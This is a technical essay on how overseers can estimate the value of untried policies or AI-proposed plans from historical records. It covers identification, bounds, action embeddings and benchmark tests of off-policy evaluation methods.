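Economists have long had to evaluate untried policies because governments keep considering new taxes and programmes. Jacob Marschak's 1953 essay *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* used the example of a monopolist facing a new tax to explain when past data can help.

For example, suppose that a firm can charge a price of 20 − q if it sells q units, that each unit costs 4 to make, and that the tax is 2 per unit. Its profit is q × (14 − q), which is largest at 7 units. The firm has learned how profit depends on output by trying various levels, without measuring demand or costs. Then the government raises the tax to 6, a rate that nobody has ever charged. In the firm's records, 7 units is still the most profitable output, but it would now earn a profit of 21. The firm knows that the tax is subtracted from what it earns on each unit, so it can subtract another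 4 per unit from its old profits. This gives q × (10 − q), which is largest at 5 units, where the profit would be 25.

The tax rate is new, but it affects profits in a way the firm already understands. Marschak's example also shows that the analyst may not need a complete model. The firm didn't have to separate demand from costs, because only their combined effect on profit mattered. James Heckman later called the principle of estimating only the combinations of parameters that the policy question requires "Marschak's maxim".

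Heckman and Edward Vytlacil, in a 2007 handbook chapter on evaluating social programmes, distinguish between evaluating a policy where it was used, forecasting its effects in a new setting, and forecasting the effects of a policy that has never been used anywhere. Reweighting old records can do the first. Using plan B on sicker patients requires the second, and using plan C requires the third. Higbee describes forecasting the effects of never-observed treatments as "a fundamental goal of econometrics".

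The usual structural approach describes the new option by attributes that it shares with tried ones, estimates what each attribute contributes, and combines the contributions. Methods that group actions by their features rely on the same idea. Suppose that plans A, B and C consist of one, two and three sessions of physiotherapy. A succeeds half the time and B 70% of the time. The overseer still needs a rule for what a third session does:

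| Assumed effect of the third session | C's success rate | Value of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Adds as much as the second session did | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Multiplies the odds of success by as much as the second did | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Adds nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Exhausts patients and undoes the gain from the second | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Each rule fits the recorded success rates of A and B perfectly and gives a single value for the system, but the calculation doesn't show that the other rules fit equally well. Evidence on more plans would help, especially plans with four or five sessions, because C would then lie between tried plans. With only A and B, the choice among the rules has to rest on knowledge of physiotherapy. Manski makes the same point about dose-response models with a fixed formula, whose precise answers are valuable if the formula is known to be correct and "illusory otherwise".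 He prefers wide bounds that rest on a credible assumption.

Robert Lucas raised a different objection in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. People choose their behaviour partly based on what they expect the policy to be, so a relation that held under the old policy may not hold under the new one. In the best-known application of his critique, past data might show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher, but once a government tries to exploit this, workers and firms come to expect higher inflation and the relation shifts. Marschak's firm could have the same problem. If buyers think the higher tax is temporary, they may put off their purchases, and the firm will mispredict demand if it relies on the old relation, even though it has calculated the tax correctly.

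An AI system's plans can also change how people behave. Suppose plan C relies on nurses calling a doctor when a patient gets worse. If the nurses come to trust the system, they may call less often than they did in the recorded data. An outcome model fitted to that data reflects how readily they called before.

The standard reply to Lucas is that some things stay the same when policy changes. Economists who build structural models try to estimate people's preferences and the available technology, and then work out how behaviour would adjust to the new policy. Similarly, how the body breaks down a drug doesn't depend on who prescribed it, though how reliably patients take the drug may. So the critique is less damaging to a forecast based on the drug's chemistry than to one based on habits in a particular hospital. But analysts still have to assume that a given parameter is stable. They can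 check whether it stayed the same through past policy changes, though this doesn't establish that it will stay the same under the new policy. The track record of structural forecasts gives some evidence of how often such assumptions hold.

### Replacing the question

Someone who doesn't want to make any of these assumptions can ask about a different policy, one whose value the record does determine. In 2019 the statistician Edward Kennedy proposed *incremental interventions*, which shift people's existing habits by a set amount. Where people gave a treatment with probability μ(x), the new policy gives it with probability

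new probability = δ × μ(x) / (δ × μ(x) + 1 − μ(x))

which multiplies the odds of treatment by δ. In the record of plans A and B, people chose B with probability 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Setting δ = 4 makes the odds even, which gives the coin-tossing policy from the earlier example, worth 0.60.

*Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2024) lets δ differ from patient to patient and searches for the choice of δ that gives the policy the highest value, if necessary under a limit on the number of patients treated or a fairness requirement. The method requires consistency and exchangeability but not positivity. Whatever δ is, the formula returns 0 when μ(x) is 0 and 1 when μ(x) is 1, so the policy never takes an action that people never took for patients with the same x.

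The method also works when propensities are tiny but positive. The weight on a treated patient is δ / (δ × μ(x) + 1 − μ(x)), which can't exceed δ when δ is above 1. A treated patient whose propensity was 0.001 would get a weight of 1,000 under a policy of treating everyone, but just under 4 under an incremental policy with δ = 4. But this incremental policy treats only about 0.4% of such patients, so the estimate is little help in predicting what would happen if everyone were treated.

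The formula gives plan C a probability of zero at any δ. Zhao and colleagues' method therefore evaluates gradual changes to existing practice. An overseer could learn from it that the hospital should use B more often, but it doesn't help estimate the value of the AI system's own policy, which uses C in 40% of cases.

### Choosing when only a range is known

An overseer has to decide whether to use the AI system even if its value remains uncertain. A cautious rule is to choose the policy whose worst possible value is highest. If we assume only the range of outcomes, the system could be worth as little as 0.42, so an overseer following this rule would choose the people's policy, which is worth 0.54. If we also assume that C's value is within 0.2 of B's, the system's worst case rises to 0.62, and the overseer would choose it over the people's policy. Under the same rule, always choosing B is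 still better, because it is known to be worth 0.70.

Higbee points out that the worst-case rule adopts a new treatment only if it outperforms the old ones in every world that fits the data and assumptions. In his Kenyan application, the rule would set everyone's price at 15 thousand shillings, a price that had already been tried, and he considers this result too conservative.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, applies worst-case reasoning to pretrial risk scores, which help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A fixed formula produces the score, so defendants with the same relevant facts always get the same recommendation, and any alternative has a propensity of zero. The method assumes that outcomes vary smoothly across defendants. As Khan and colleagues describe it, the method then calculates a cautious lower limit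 on the value of each candidate rule and picks the rule with the highest limit. The record contains the results of the existing rule, but wherever a new rule differs, the method assumes the worst outcome that smoothness allows. It therefore tends to keep the existing rule unless the evidence for a change is strong. A court may want that bias when a mistake could send someone to jail or release someone dangerous. But the protection depends on the choice of L, because if outcomes vary faster than L allows, the new rule could be worse than its calculated worst case.

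A lower limit may be good enough for choosing a rule but useless for estimating that rule's value. Khan and colleagues note that subtracting 100 from every rule's lower limit would not change which rule is chosen. An overseer who wants to know how good the chosen rule is needs the tightest limits the assumptions permit.

A planner can also compare options by their worst *regret* instead of their worst outcome. Regret is the amount by which a choice falls short of the best available option. In the simplified version of the Kenyan example, suppose the planner can offer only 10 or 15 thousand shillings. The tried price, 15, is worth 4.5, and the untried price, 10, is worth between 4.0 and 5.2. Choosing 15 therefore falls short by up to 0.7, and choosing 10 by up to 0.5, so a planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret picks the untried price. For a choice between treating and not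 treating, *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) shows that this *minimax-regret* rule depends on the midpoint of the bounds, not their lower end. The midpoint here is 4.6, just above the 4.5 from the tried price. In Higbee's full analysis, which sets prices by household size and income, the rule gives more than 97% of households a price that the experiment never offered.

The rule would also choose the AI system over the people, since the midpoint of its range, 0.62, is above 0.54. But its choice can depend on options that nobody intends to use. If always choosing B is also an option, the rule selects it, because its maximum regret is 0.12, compared with 0.28 for the AI system. Adding the option of always choosing C, which might be worth 1, raises the maximum regret of always choosing B to 0.30. The AI system's maximum stays at 0.28, so the rule switches to the AI system.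 This happens even though nothing new has been learned about C, and always choosing C is a poor option, with a possible regret of 0.70.

One could also assign probabilities to C's possible success rates and maximise the expected value. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the system's expected value is 0.62. Higbee is concerned that the initial probabilities still have a substantial influence even in large samples.

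### What "even in principle" means

The proofs show that the outcomes of A and B alone don't determine the success rate of C, the untried plan. Even a more capable AI system couldn't work it out from those outcomes without other knowledge.

But the outcomes can be combined with an assumption that connects C to A or B, and together they give a range or a single value for C. If the assumption is true, so is the result, and an overseer with good reasons to believe the assumption has learned something about C from history.

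The recorded outcomes can sometimes show that such an assumption is false. A sudden drop in B's success rate between neighbouring severity scores rules out a small L. If dose 2 works worse than dose 1, more of the drug is not always better. An analyst with records of many plans can fit a structural model to some of them and see how well it predicts the rest. Passing these tests is a reason to trust a model more, but the tests only cover actions that people have taken. The four rules for the third session pass every test that the outcomes of A and B allow, yet their estimates of C's success rate range from 0.50 to 0.90.

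Support for an assumption about C therefore has to come from outside those outcomes, for instance from knowledge of how the treatment works or from the success of similar assumptions in the past. Even evaluating A and B from ordinary hospital records requires exchangeability, which analysts can't confirm from the records either. Evaluating an untried action requires a further assumption in addition.

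The strength of the added assumption depends on the decision. To prefer the AI system to the people, an overseer has to believe only that C succeeds more than 30% of the time, which is true under all four rules for the third session. To prefer it to a policy of always choosing B, the overseer has to believe that C succeeds more than 70% of the time, which is true under only two of the rules.

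## Plans of many steps, and what counts as a new action

Plans A, B and C were single choices, but a treatment plan or a business strategy may consist of dozens. Suppose an AI system's plan has 20 steps, and at each step people would have taken the system's action half the time. Every step is familiar. The importance weight of a record that follows the whole plan is the product of the weights of its steps:

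weight of the plan = [π(a₁ | x₁) / μ(a₁ | x₁)] × … × [π(a₂₀ | x₂₀) / μ(a₂₀ | x₂₀)]

Suppose a plan has 20 steps and people choose the system's action half the time at each one, where each situation x includes what has happened so far. The system always takes its action, so each factor is 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the plan's weight is their product, 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. People would complete such a plan about once in a million cases, so a record of 100,000 cases has about a 9% chance of containing at least one example. If people had agreed with the system 90% of the time at each step, the weight would be about 8.

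Strictly speaking, the plan satisfies positivity. *A scoping review of studies using observational data*, which covers multi-step medical treatment, requires each whole regimen to have a probability above zero for each patient, and this plan's probability is one in a million. An analyst can also learn from cases that follow only part of the plan, as Liu and Xiong do by weighting each reward only by the decisions made up to that point. About 98 of the 100,000 cases would follow the first ten steps, which is enough for a rough estimate of anything that happens by then, but the outcome that matters usually comes at the end.

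An overseer might instead judge the steps one at a time, replacing a single human decision with the system's and leaving the other 19 alone. Each comparison then needs a weight of only 2, but the effects may not add up. In the systems that Liu and Xiong study, calling a new AI agent early on and letting a later agent read its output help only when done together. Also including the effects of pairs of steps works if the new policy is close to the old one. With 20 decisions, free calls and scores between 0 and 1, if the new policy decides differently at most 2.5% of the time in any situation, one of their bounds puts the error from ignoring groups of three or more steps at no more than 0.22. For a system that disagrees with people half the time, the same bound is in the hundreds of millions, so it is useless.

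A step that nobody ever took causes a different kind of failure. If step 7 has a propensity of zero, one factor in the product has a zero denominator, and more records don't help. A patient who received an untried drug at step 7 may also be in a condition that no recorded patient was ever in, so even an ordinary action at step 8 has no recorded outcomes for that condition. Similarly, games of Go soon reach positions that no earlier recorded game contains. If the patient's condition later resembles that of recorded patients, the analyst can use the record again, but only by assuming that the files describe everything relevant that the drug changed.

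Even if the system has only a 1% chance of taking an untried action at each step, 18% of its 20-step plans will contain at least one. By the two-worlds argument, the worst-case error for outcomes between 0 and 1 is then at least 0.09.

### The same plan at three levels of detail

Suppose the 20 steps are 20 days, and on each day doctors gave or withheld a drug with equal probability. A plan that gives the drug on ten particular days has a propensity of about one in a million, but 17.6% of all possible patterns contain exactly ten doses. If only the number of doses matters, the analyst can use all the patients who received ten doses, and the weight falls from about a million to less than 6. The estimate may be wrong if the timing also matters.

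Whether a plan is new therefore depends on how one describes it. Almost every written plan is new if compared word for word with earlier ones. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) study actions such as text messages and headlines, and note that past behaviour covers only a tiny fraction of what someone could have written.

A hypothetical software company has records of 1,000 contract renewals. Managers chose by lottery which customers would pay more and how much notice they would get. They raised the price for 300 customers. Of these, 240 learned of the rise shortly before the renewal date, and 144 of them renewed (0.60). The other 60 had at least two months' notice, and 48 of them renewed (0.80). An AI system proposes sending every customer a letter that announces an 8% price rise with two months' notice and promises no further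 rise for two years. No manager had ever made that promise.

| Description of the plan | Matching records | Weight | Estimated renewal rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the price | 300 | 3.3 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Raise the price with two months' notice | 60 | 16.7 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Send this exact letter | 0 | undefined | none | none |

The coarsest description has plenty of overlap, the middle one has some, and the exact letter has none. Overlap also has to hold for each type of customer. If managers had given long notice only to large customers, the middle description would have no overlap for small customers.

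The two estimates measure different things. The first, 0.64, is the renewal rate when managers raise prices in their usual way, mostly at short notice. It is a fair estimate for the AI system's letter only if the details of a price rise make no difference to renewals.

### Overlap between features

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, state precisely when a description can replace the action. They describe each action by features e, which they call an *action embedding*. For a film, these might be its genre and director. The probability that a policy produces features e in situation x is

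p(e | x, π) = Σₐ p(e | x, a) × π(a | x)

and the weight of a record depends on its features instead of its action:

w(x, e) = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, μ)

The weighted average of outcomes is then unbiased if two conditions hold in addition to the usual ones. *Common embedding support* means that if p(e | x, π) > 0 then p(e | x, μ) > 0, so in each situation people must sometimes have produced every set of features that the new policy may produce. *No direct effect* means that the action affects the outcome only through its features, so once we know the situation and the features, knowing the action gives no further information about the outcome.

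In their toy example, people choose plan A 80% of the time, plan B 20% and plan C never. The target policy chooses B 80% of the time and C 20%. To make this concrete, suppose that each plan leads, partly by chance, to one of three drugs, and that only the drug matters.

| Drug | Chance under A | Under B | Under C | People | Target policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
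| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

With ordinary weights, each B record would count 4 times and C would have no weight. But the record includes patients who received each of the three drugs, so every drug has a weight, and none exceeds 1.5. Suppose the drugs succeed in 90%, 10% and 90% of cases, which fits the recorded success rates of A and B. In 1,000 cases they produce 270, 45 and 225 successes. The weighted total is 405 + 25 + 270 = 700 successes per 1,000 cases, so the target policy has a value of 0.70, even though it uses a plan that nobody had tried. The calculation also requires the frequency with which C leads to each drug, which isn't in the record, so someone has to work it out from the plan itself.

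If actions do have a direct effect, Saito and Joachims show that the estimate has the following bias, averaged over the situations and features in the record:

Σ μ(a | x, e) × μ(b | x, e) × [q(x, a, e) − q(x, b, e)] × [w(x, b) − w(x, a)], summing over pairs of actions a and b

Here μ(a | x, e) is the share of action a among the recorded actions with features e in situation x, q(x, a, e) is the average outcome of action a with those features, and w(x, a) is the ordinary weight. The bias is large if several actions share the same features, their outcomes differ, and the new policy favours different actions among them than people did.

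We can check this on the contract renewals. Suppose a policy always gives two months' notice, but the only feature is "raise the price". Short notice makes up 80% of the recorded price rises and has a weight of 0, while long notice makes up 20% and has a weight of 16.7. The sum is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.80) × 16.7 = −0.53. Price rises make up 30% of the record, so the bias is 0.3 × −0.53 = −0.16, which equals the estimate of 0.64 minus the true value of 0.80.

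This formula doesn't apply to the AI system's letter, because an action that nobody took has no ordinary weight. The bias is the average recorded outcome for the letter's features minus the letter's own average outcome, which the record doesn't contain.

### Weaker conditions

No direct effect is a strong condition, and Saito and Joachims acknowledge that it is hard to verify from logs. Saito, Ren and Joachims (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling*, replace it with a weaker one. They sort actions into clusters, weight the records by cluster, and use an outcome model m for the differences within a cluster:

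estimated V(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ { w(xᵢ, cᵢ) × [yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)] + Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) m(xᵢ, a) }

This is the doubly robust formula with the weight of the cluster c in place of the weight of the action. The estimate is unbiased if every cluster the new policy uses occurs in the record and the model is right about the differences between actions in the same cluster. The second requirement, called *local correctness*, can hold even if the model is wrong about the overall level.

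Suppose a model predicts renewal rates of 0.30 for price rises at short notice and 0.50 for those at long notice. Both are far too low, but the difference of 0.20 between them is correct. The model predicts 102 renewals among the 300 price rises, 90 fewer than the actual 192. Multiplying this excess of 90 by the weight of 3.33 and dividing by 1,000 gives a correction of 0.30. Adding that to the model's 0.50 for long notice gives the correct rate of 0.80.

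For the AI system's letter, the model would also have to predict how much the two-year promise adds. Saito and colleagues prefer to fit the differences on pairs of recorded outcomes from the same situation, but no such pairs exist for a letter that nobody has sent. So the method uses data on other actions in the cluster well, but its estimate for the new letter still depends on an untested prediction.

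*Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) treats a new action as a new combination of familiar features. Its example is a thumbnail image for a film, described by the characters it shows and the title's position and size. If the effects of these features add up, the analyst can learn the effect of each feature in a new thumbnail from other thumbnails.

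Suppose the software company has more records, in which the two-year promise appears only in letters sent at short notice, where it raised renewals from 0.60 to 0.70. Adding the effects of long notice and the promise gives a renewal rate of 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.90 for a letter with both. But customers who have had two months to compare prices may care either more or less about the promise than customers given short notice.

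Kishimoto and colleagues therefore allow some features to interact, provided people have tried every combination of those features. One of their simulations has five features with three possible values each, which makes 243 possible actions. If all the effects add up, the record needs to contain only the 15 individual values. If two features may interact, it needs all 9 combinations of those two and the 9 values of the other three. If all five may interact, it needs all 243 actions, so no action can be new. Even when effects are additive, having every value in the record isn't enough by itself. If managers had always combined long notice with the promise, nobody could tell how much each contributed.

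### Coarse and fine descriptions

A more detailed description is more likely to include everything that affects the outcome, but fewer records match it. If every letter has its own unique description, each description matches no more records than the letter itself, and the original overlap problem returns. Saito and colleagues note that with very detailed features the weights become almost the same as the ordinary ones. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Policy Convolution* (2023) gives the example of drug doses, where dividing the dose into fine enough steps creates too many possible actions for the usual estimators to work well.

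Saito and Joachims find that leaving out some relevant features can make an estimate more accurate overall, because the gain in precision outweighs the added bias. This is reasonable when the record is small, but the bias remains however much data is added. The right features may also differ between situations, since the same action can have different results in each. *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2025) therefore presents a method that learns descriptions that depend on both the situation and the action.

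Schweisthal and colleagues learn a small number of categories, which they call codes, from the recorded texts. The codes have to predict the outcome while also occurring in a wide range of situations. A new policy then chooses a code, and the question is who writes the text. They prove that

value of the new policy = value at the level of codes + deployment gap

The code-level value is what the policy would achieve if the texts for each code still came from the same source. The deployment gap is the change in outcome when the source changes. In the renewals example, if a system decides which customers should pay more and the managers write the letters as usual, the record determines the result. If the system writes its own letters, the gap is unknown, and Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the record can't determine it when the managers would never have sent those letters. The new policy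 could be worse than the old one even if its choice of codes is better.

Their method avoids the gap by requesting texts from the system that produced the record until one has the chosen code. If 6% of a company's letters announce a price rise with long notice, getting such a letter takes about 17 attempts on average. An overseer could similarly adopt an AI system's strategy and have the staff carry it out. The record would then determine the value, but the company would give up any benefit from the AI system's better writing.

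### What makes a treatment well defined

Medical statistics has the same trade-off, between positivity and consistency. Consistency is the condition that the recorded treatment is the one the analyst has in mind. According to *Implementing TMLE in the presence of a continuous outcome*, there should be no ambiguity about dosage, length of treatment or other such factors. A coarse description of the treatment makes positivity more plausible but consistency less plausible.

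*Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of "starting breastfeeding". Some mothers who start continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some also use formula. An infant's weight at three months may depend on these differences, so a programme that persuades more mothers to start could have a different effect from the one in the record. A similar problem arises in *Longitudinal causal effect of modified creatinine index on all-cause mortality*, which studies an index that doctors measure in patients with kidney failure. Diet, exercise or treatment of inflammation can all change the index, and each may affect survival differently. "Raise the index" is therefore too vague to have a single effect, even if the record includes patients at every level of the index.

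It is less clear how much detail is enough. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in their *Authors' Reply to* VanderWeele and colleagues, object that researchers who demand well-defined interventions don't explain what makes an intervention well defined. They have a point, because one can always add another detail to a treatment. Saito and Joachims' second condition offers a workable answer for evaluation, which is that a description is detailed enough if the details it omits don't change the outcome. But whether they change it is an empirical question, and we may not be able to answer it from the record.

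### Features that people left out

People mostly record what they think matters. An AI system that plans better than they do may have found something they overlooked, such as the order in which a letter presents its points. The no-direct-effect condition then fails for the plans an overseer most wants to evaluate. If the wording of the system's letter raises renewals to 0.90, an estimate based on price and notice alone will still be 0.80.

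The error can also go the other way. A letter could give two months' notice in small print that few customers read and perform no better than one sent at short notice. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) points out that weighting by cluster doesn't help choose among the actions in the best cluster, because it treats them all as equally valid. Such estimates therefore give a system that uses them to select letters no basis for avoiding the small print.

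Existing records can reveal some omissions. If letters with the same recorded features, sent to similar customers, led to different renewal rates, something is missing from the features. Suppose two managers each wrote 30 of the 60 long-notice letters, and their renewal rates were 0.90 and 0.70. The difference has a standard error of about 0.10, so it would be a reason to read the letters closely but not firm evidence. With more data, an analyst could test whether adding the full text to the features improves a model's predictions of renewals in new cases.

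These tests work only for features that varied among the letters people wrote. If no manager ever promised a stable price, comparing their letters won't show what such a promise does. Other organisations may have tried it. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2025) evaluates an action that is new in one hospital or country by using records from similar places that have used it. Someone then has to judge which places are similar enough, and the method doesn't help with a plan that nobody has tried anywhere.

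A direct test of such a plan requires new outcome data. The company could give its managers the description of the AI system's plan, have them write their own letters from it, and randomly assign each customer to receive either a manager's letter or the system's. A clear difference in renewal rates would show that the description omits something important, but would not identify what was omitted.

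## Experiments in which the true value is known

Researchers can test these methods on data in which the outcome of every action is already known, without sending new letters or treating new patients. They hide some of the actions and compare each method's answer with the true value.

These experiments often use labelled data. CIFAR10, for example, is a collection of small photographs that each show one of ten kinds of object. A researcher treats each photograph as a situation and each label as an action, which succeeds if the label is correct. A logging policy labels the photographs, and the record contains only the label it picked and whether that label was right. If the policy labelled a cat as a dog, the record shows that "dog" was wrong but not whether "cat" would have been right. To create untried actions, the researcher sets the policy's small probabilities to zero. The researcher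 still knows the right label for every photograph, so they can calculate the true value of any policy.

Such an experiment measures the size and direction of the errors and shows whether warning signs in the record coincide with them. It can't measure the outcome of a plan that nobody has tried, because the experimenters must know the outcome of every hidden action in advance. Most of these experiments also hide an action only in some situations, so they are closer to using plan B on sicker patients than to using plan C, which no patient ever received.

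### Hiding up to four-fifths of the actions

Sachdeva and colleagues tested several remedies on CIFAR10 and on credit-card fraud data, in which they designated some features as actions and rewards. They set every propensity below 0.01 to zero and made the logging policy increasingly predictable, until about 80% of the actions had no chance of appearing. They scored the policies each method learned, not its value estimates, and averaged the scores over five runs.

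| Method | What it does with hidden actions | Quality of the learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | Counts their reward as 0 | Fell as more actions were hidden |
| Action restriction | Forbids them | Poor |
| Conservative extrapolation | Assumes the worst possible reward | Usually below regression extrapolation |
| Regression extrapolation | Uses an outcome model's prediction | Usually above conservative extrapolation |
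| Doubly robust | Uses the same prediction, and corrects the model on recorded actions | Good on both data sets |
| Policy restriction | Caps how often the policy may choose them | Good on both data sets |

Forbidding hidden actions removes all the bias, so bias can't explain why that method did badly. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that it often ruled out the best action. It also gained the least from more data, because forbidden actions stay forbidden however much data there is. Plain weighting did much worse after the researchers shifted the credit-card rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. It implicitly gives hidden actions a reward of zero, which the shift turned from the worst possible reward into the best.

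Policy restriction uses the average weight, which in a large record equals 1 minus the unsupported share. An analyst can therefore cap that share by keeping the average weight above a minimum. The researchers checked this relationship with a policy that chose all actions equally often and a logging policy that never used 60% to 80% of them. The average weight and the true unsupported share added up to within about 1% of 1, and the random error in the sum shrank as the record grew.

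Someone still has to set the cap. One option is to try several caps and estimate the value of each resulting policy, but this again requires a guess about the hidden actions. Sachdeva and colleagues propose a guess that needs no outcome model. They construct a policy that favours the actions people took most rarely, estimate its value by weighting, and assume that hidden actions do equally well. With 81% of the CIFAR10 labels hidden, this led to a policy that labelled 84.7% of test photographs correctly. An outcome model led to 85.2%, as good as choosing with full knowledge, and assuming the worst led to 83.5%. (The paper calls these figures error rates, but they match the accuracies in its graphs.)

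The outcome models in these tests were good. When the researchers trained them on only some of the input features, all three methods that use an outcome model, including the doubly robust one, produced substantially worse policies, but policy restriction was unaffected.

On the credit-card data, the outcome model seemed better at ranking actions than at predicting their rewards. A model like this can produce a good policy and still give an overseer a wrong estimate of that policy's success rate.

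### How often bounds contain the truth

Khan and colleagues scored estimates of value directly, using a yeast data set with 1,299 examples, eight features and four classes. The target policy drew labels from a fitted model's probabilities. The logging policy drew from the same probabilities after every one below 0.05 was set to zero. At most three of an example's four labels can have probabilities below 0.05, so the labels the logging policy could not choose made up less than 15% of the target policy's choices.

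The researchers drew 10,000 samples of each size and calculated bounds under various values of L, the assumed limit on how fast outcomes change between situations. The table gives the share of samples in which the bounds contained the true value, allowing a margin of 0.01.

| Assumed L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
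| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit (Manski bounds) | 75% | 96% | 99% |

The bounds in the bottom row rest only on the assumption that success rates lie between 0 and 1, which is certain here. They still missed the true value in a quarter of the samples with 1,000 records, because the analyst has to estimate the supported part of the value from the same limited data. An overseer with few records should therefore not treat calculated bounds as guaranteed, even if the assumption behind them is certain.

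The failures at L = 1 and L = 2 have another cause. When the fitted success rates change faster among the recorded cases than L allows, no bounds exist, and the researchers counted this as a miss. With L = 2, this happened in 0.5% of the samples of 5,000 records and in 89% of the samples of 10,000. An analyst with 5,000 records would almost never have rejected this assumption, while one with 10,000 usually would have. L = 5 passed every time, but it assumes very little, because it allows two cases that differ by 0.2 in a single feature to have success rates of 0 and 1.

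The bounds can be very narrow when few choices are hidden and the assumption is strong. With L = 1 and simplified yes-or-no features, their average width was 0.003 at 1,000 records. Ben-Michael and colleagues designed their bounds for choosing a policy cautiously, and those were 43% to 58% wider across the sample sizes tested.

For a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site picked its featured article at random. They imagined a policy under which visitors who seemed unlikely to click saw only articles that the site expected to do well, and kept the 10,086 visits that fit this policy. They used these visits to evaluate policies that show the full range of articles to some of the visitors who seemed unlikely to click. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points lacked overlap, depending on the policy. The random data provided an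 independent estimate of each policy's click rate.

The outcome model alone overestimated the click rate, probably because it had seen the hidden articles only with keener visitors. The error grew with the number of points that lacked overlap. The bounds corrected for this by widening as the error grew, and for larger values of L they consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the random data. With L = 1, they were 73.5% narrower than the Manski bounds for the policy with the most missing overlap and 91.5% narrower for the one with the least. Manski bounds are very loose here because they allow every visitor to click on a hidden article, whereas a realistic target is a 4.5% click rate.

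### Rare actions and a fixed budget

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026), a separate paper from the tool-ranking study above, examines a case where actions can be rare but are never absent. It considers organisations that can treat only a fraction k of people, such as by sending a special offer to 20% of customers. The target policy treats only the people with the highest scores. Every propensity in the benchmark is at least 0.02, so no weight exceeds 50 and the value of every policy is identified. Any failure is therefore due to near violations of overlap or poor models, not to propensities of zero.

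The benchmark compares six estimators on five data sets. On the two where the outcomes of both actions are known exactly, the typical error was 2.9% of the true value for an outcome model, 3.0% for the doubly robust estimator, 4.2% for self-normalised weighting and 5.7% for plain weighting. The other three come from randomised trials, where the "truth" is an estimate, and the six estimators' errors were all between 3.7% and 4.0%. When Li calculated that estimate from people whose data the estimators had not used, the errors rose by 48% to 114%, and the outcome model, which had not been the best method on any of the three, became the best on all of them. A test against an estimated truth can therefore favour methods that share its random errors.

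Whether weighting works depends mainly on how often the people in the record did what the target policy would do. Let q(x) be the probability that the logging policy takes the target policy's action in situation x. For a target policy that always picks a single action, in a large record,

effective sample size / number of records = 1 / (average of 1 / q(x))

Suppose that q is 0.98 in 60% of situations and 0.02 in the rest. The average of 1/q is 0.6 / 0.98 + 0.4 / 0.02 = 20.6, so 1,000 records give an effective sample size of about 49. The two policies agree most of the time, but the few records that bear on their disagreements dominate the estimate. A more predictable logging policy makes the record more useful if its choices match the target policy's.

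Li varied this agreement by basing the logging policy on the target policy's own scores, on another model's scores, or on unrelated scores. With the most predictable logging policies, the typical effective sample size was 56% of the record when the logging policy used the target policy's scores, 42% when it used another model's, and 19% when it used unrelated scores. Plain weighting was off by more than 10% in 8%, 13% and 32% of the test settings, in the same order.

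The effective sample size was a fairly good warning sign across records. When a setting where plain weighting failed was paired at random with one where it didn't, the failed setting had the lower effective sample size 85% of the time, and 83% on a new group of simulated data sets. But the threshold that separated safe from unsafe settings didn't carry over to new data. The warning was also much weaker within a single record, which is all an overseer usually has. Li ranked 12 target policies on each of 450 records, and a lower effective sample size went with a larger error in only 58% of the records.

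These results assume that the analyst knows the propensities, which is rarely true of human decisions. With estimated propensities, plain weighting was off by more than 10% in between 37% and 63% of settings, depending on the propensity model, compared with 6.3% when the propensities were known. Li describes this as a hard case because the logging policy was difficult to reconstruct from the data. The doubly robust estimator's typical error hardly changed.

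A poor propensity model can also make the effective sample size a misleading warning sign. If the analyst assumes that everyone had the same chance of treatment, the weights no longer show which actions were rare. The effective sample size then mostly reflects how many records match the target policy, and in this benchmark that number was highest where the true propensities were most extreme. The typical error of plain weighting was 3.7% in the quarter of settings with the lowest apparent effective sample size and 34.9% in the quarter with the highest. With a flexible propensity model, the effective sample size was about as informative a warning sign as it was with the true propensities, even though plain weighting did badly with that model.

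### Using the same data to choose and to evaluate

In the experiments so far, the target policy was fixed before the evaluation. An AI system may instead learn its policy from the same record that its overseers use to judge it. Li finds that this makes the system look better than it is. In eight simulated settings with known outcomes, the doubly robust estimate exceeded the policy's true value by 6% to 39%. Li found no material overestimate in the three randomised trials, which have yes-or-no outcomes.

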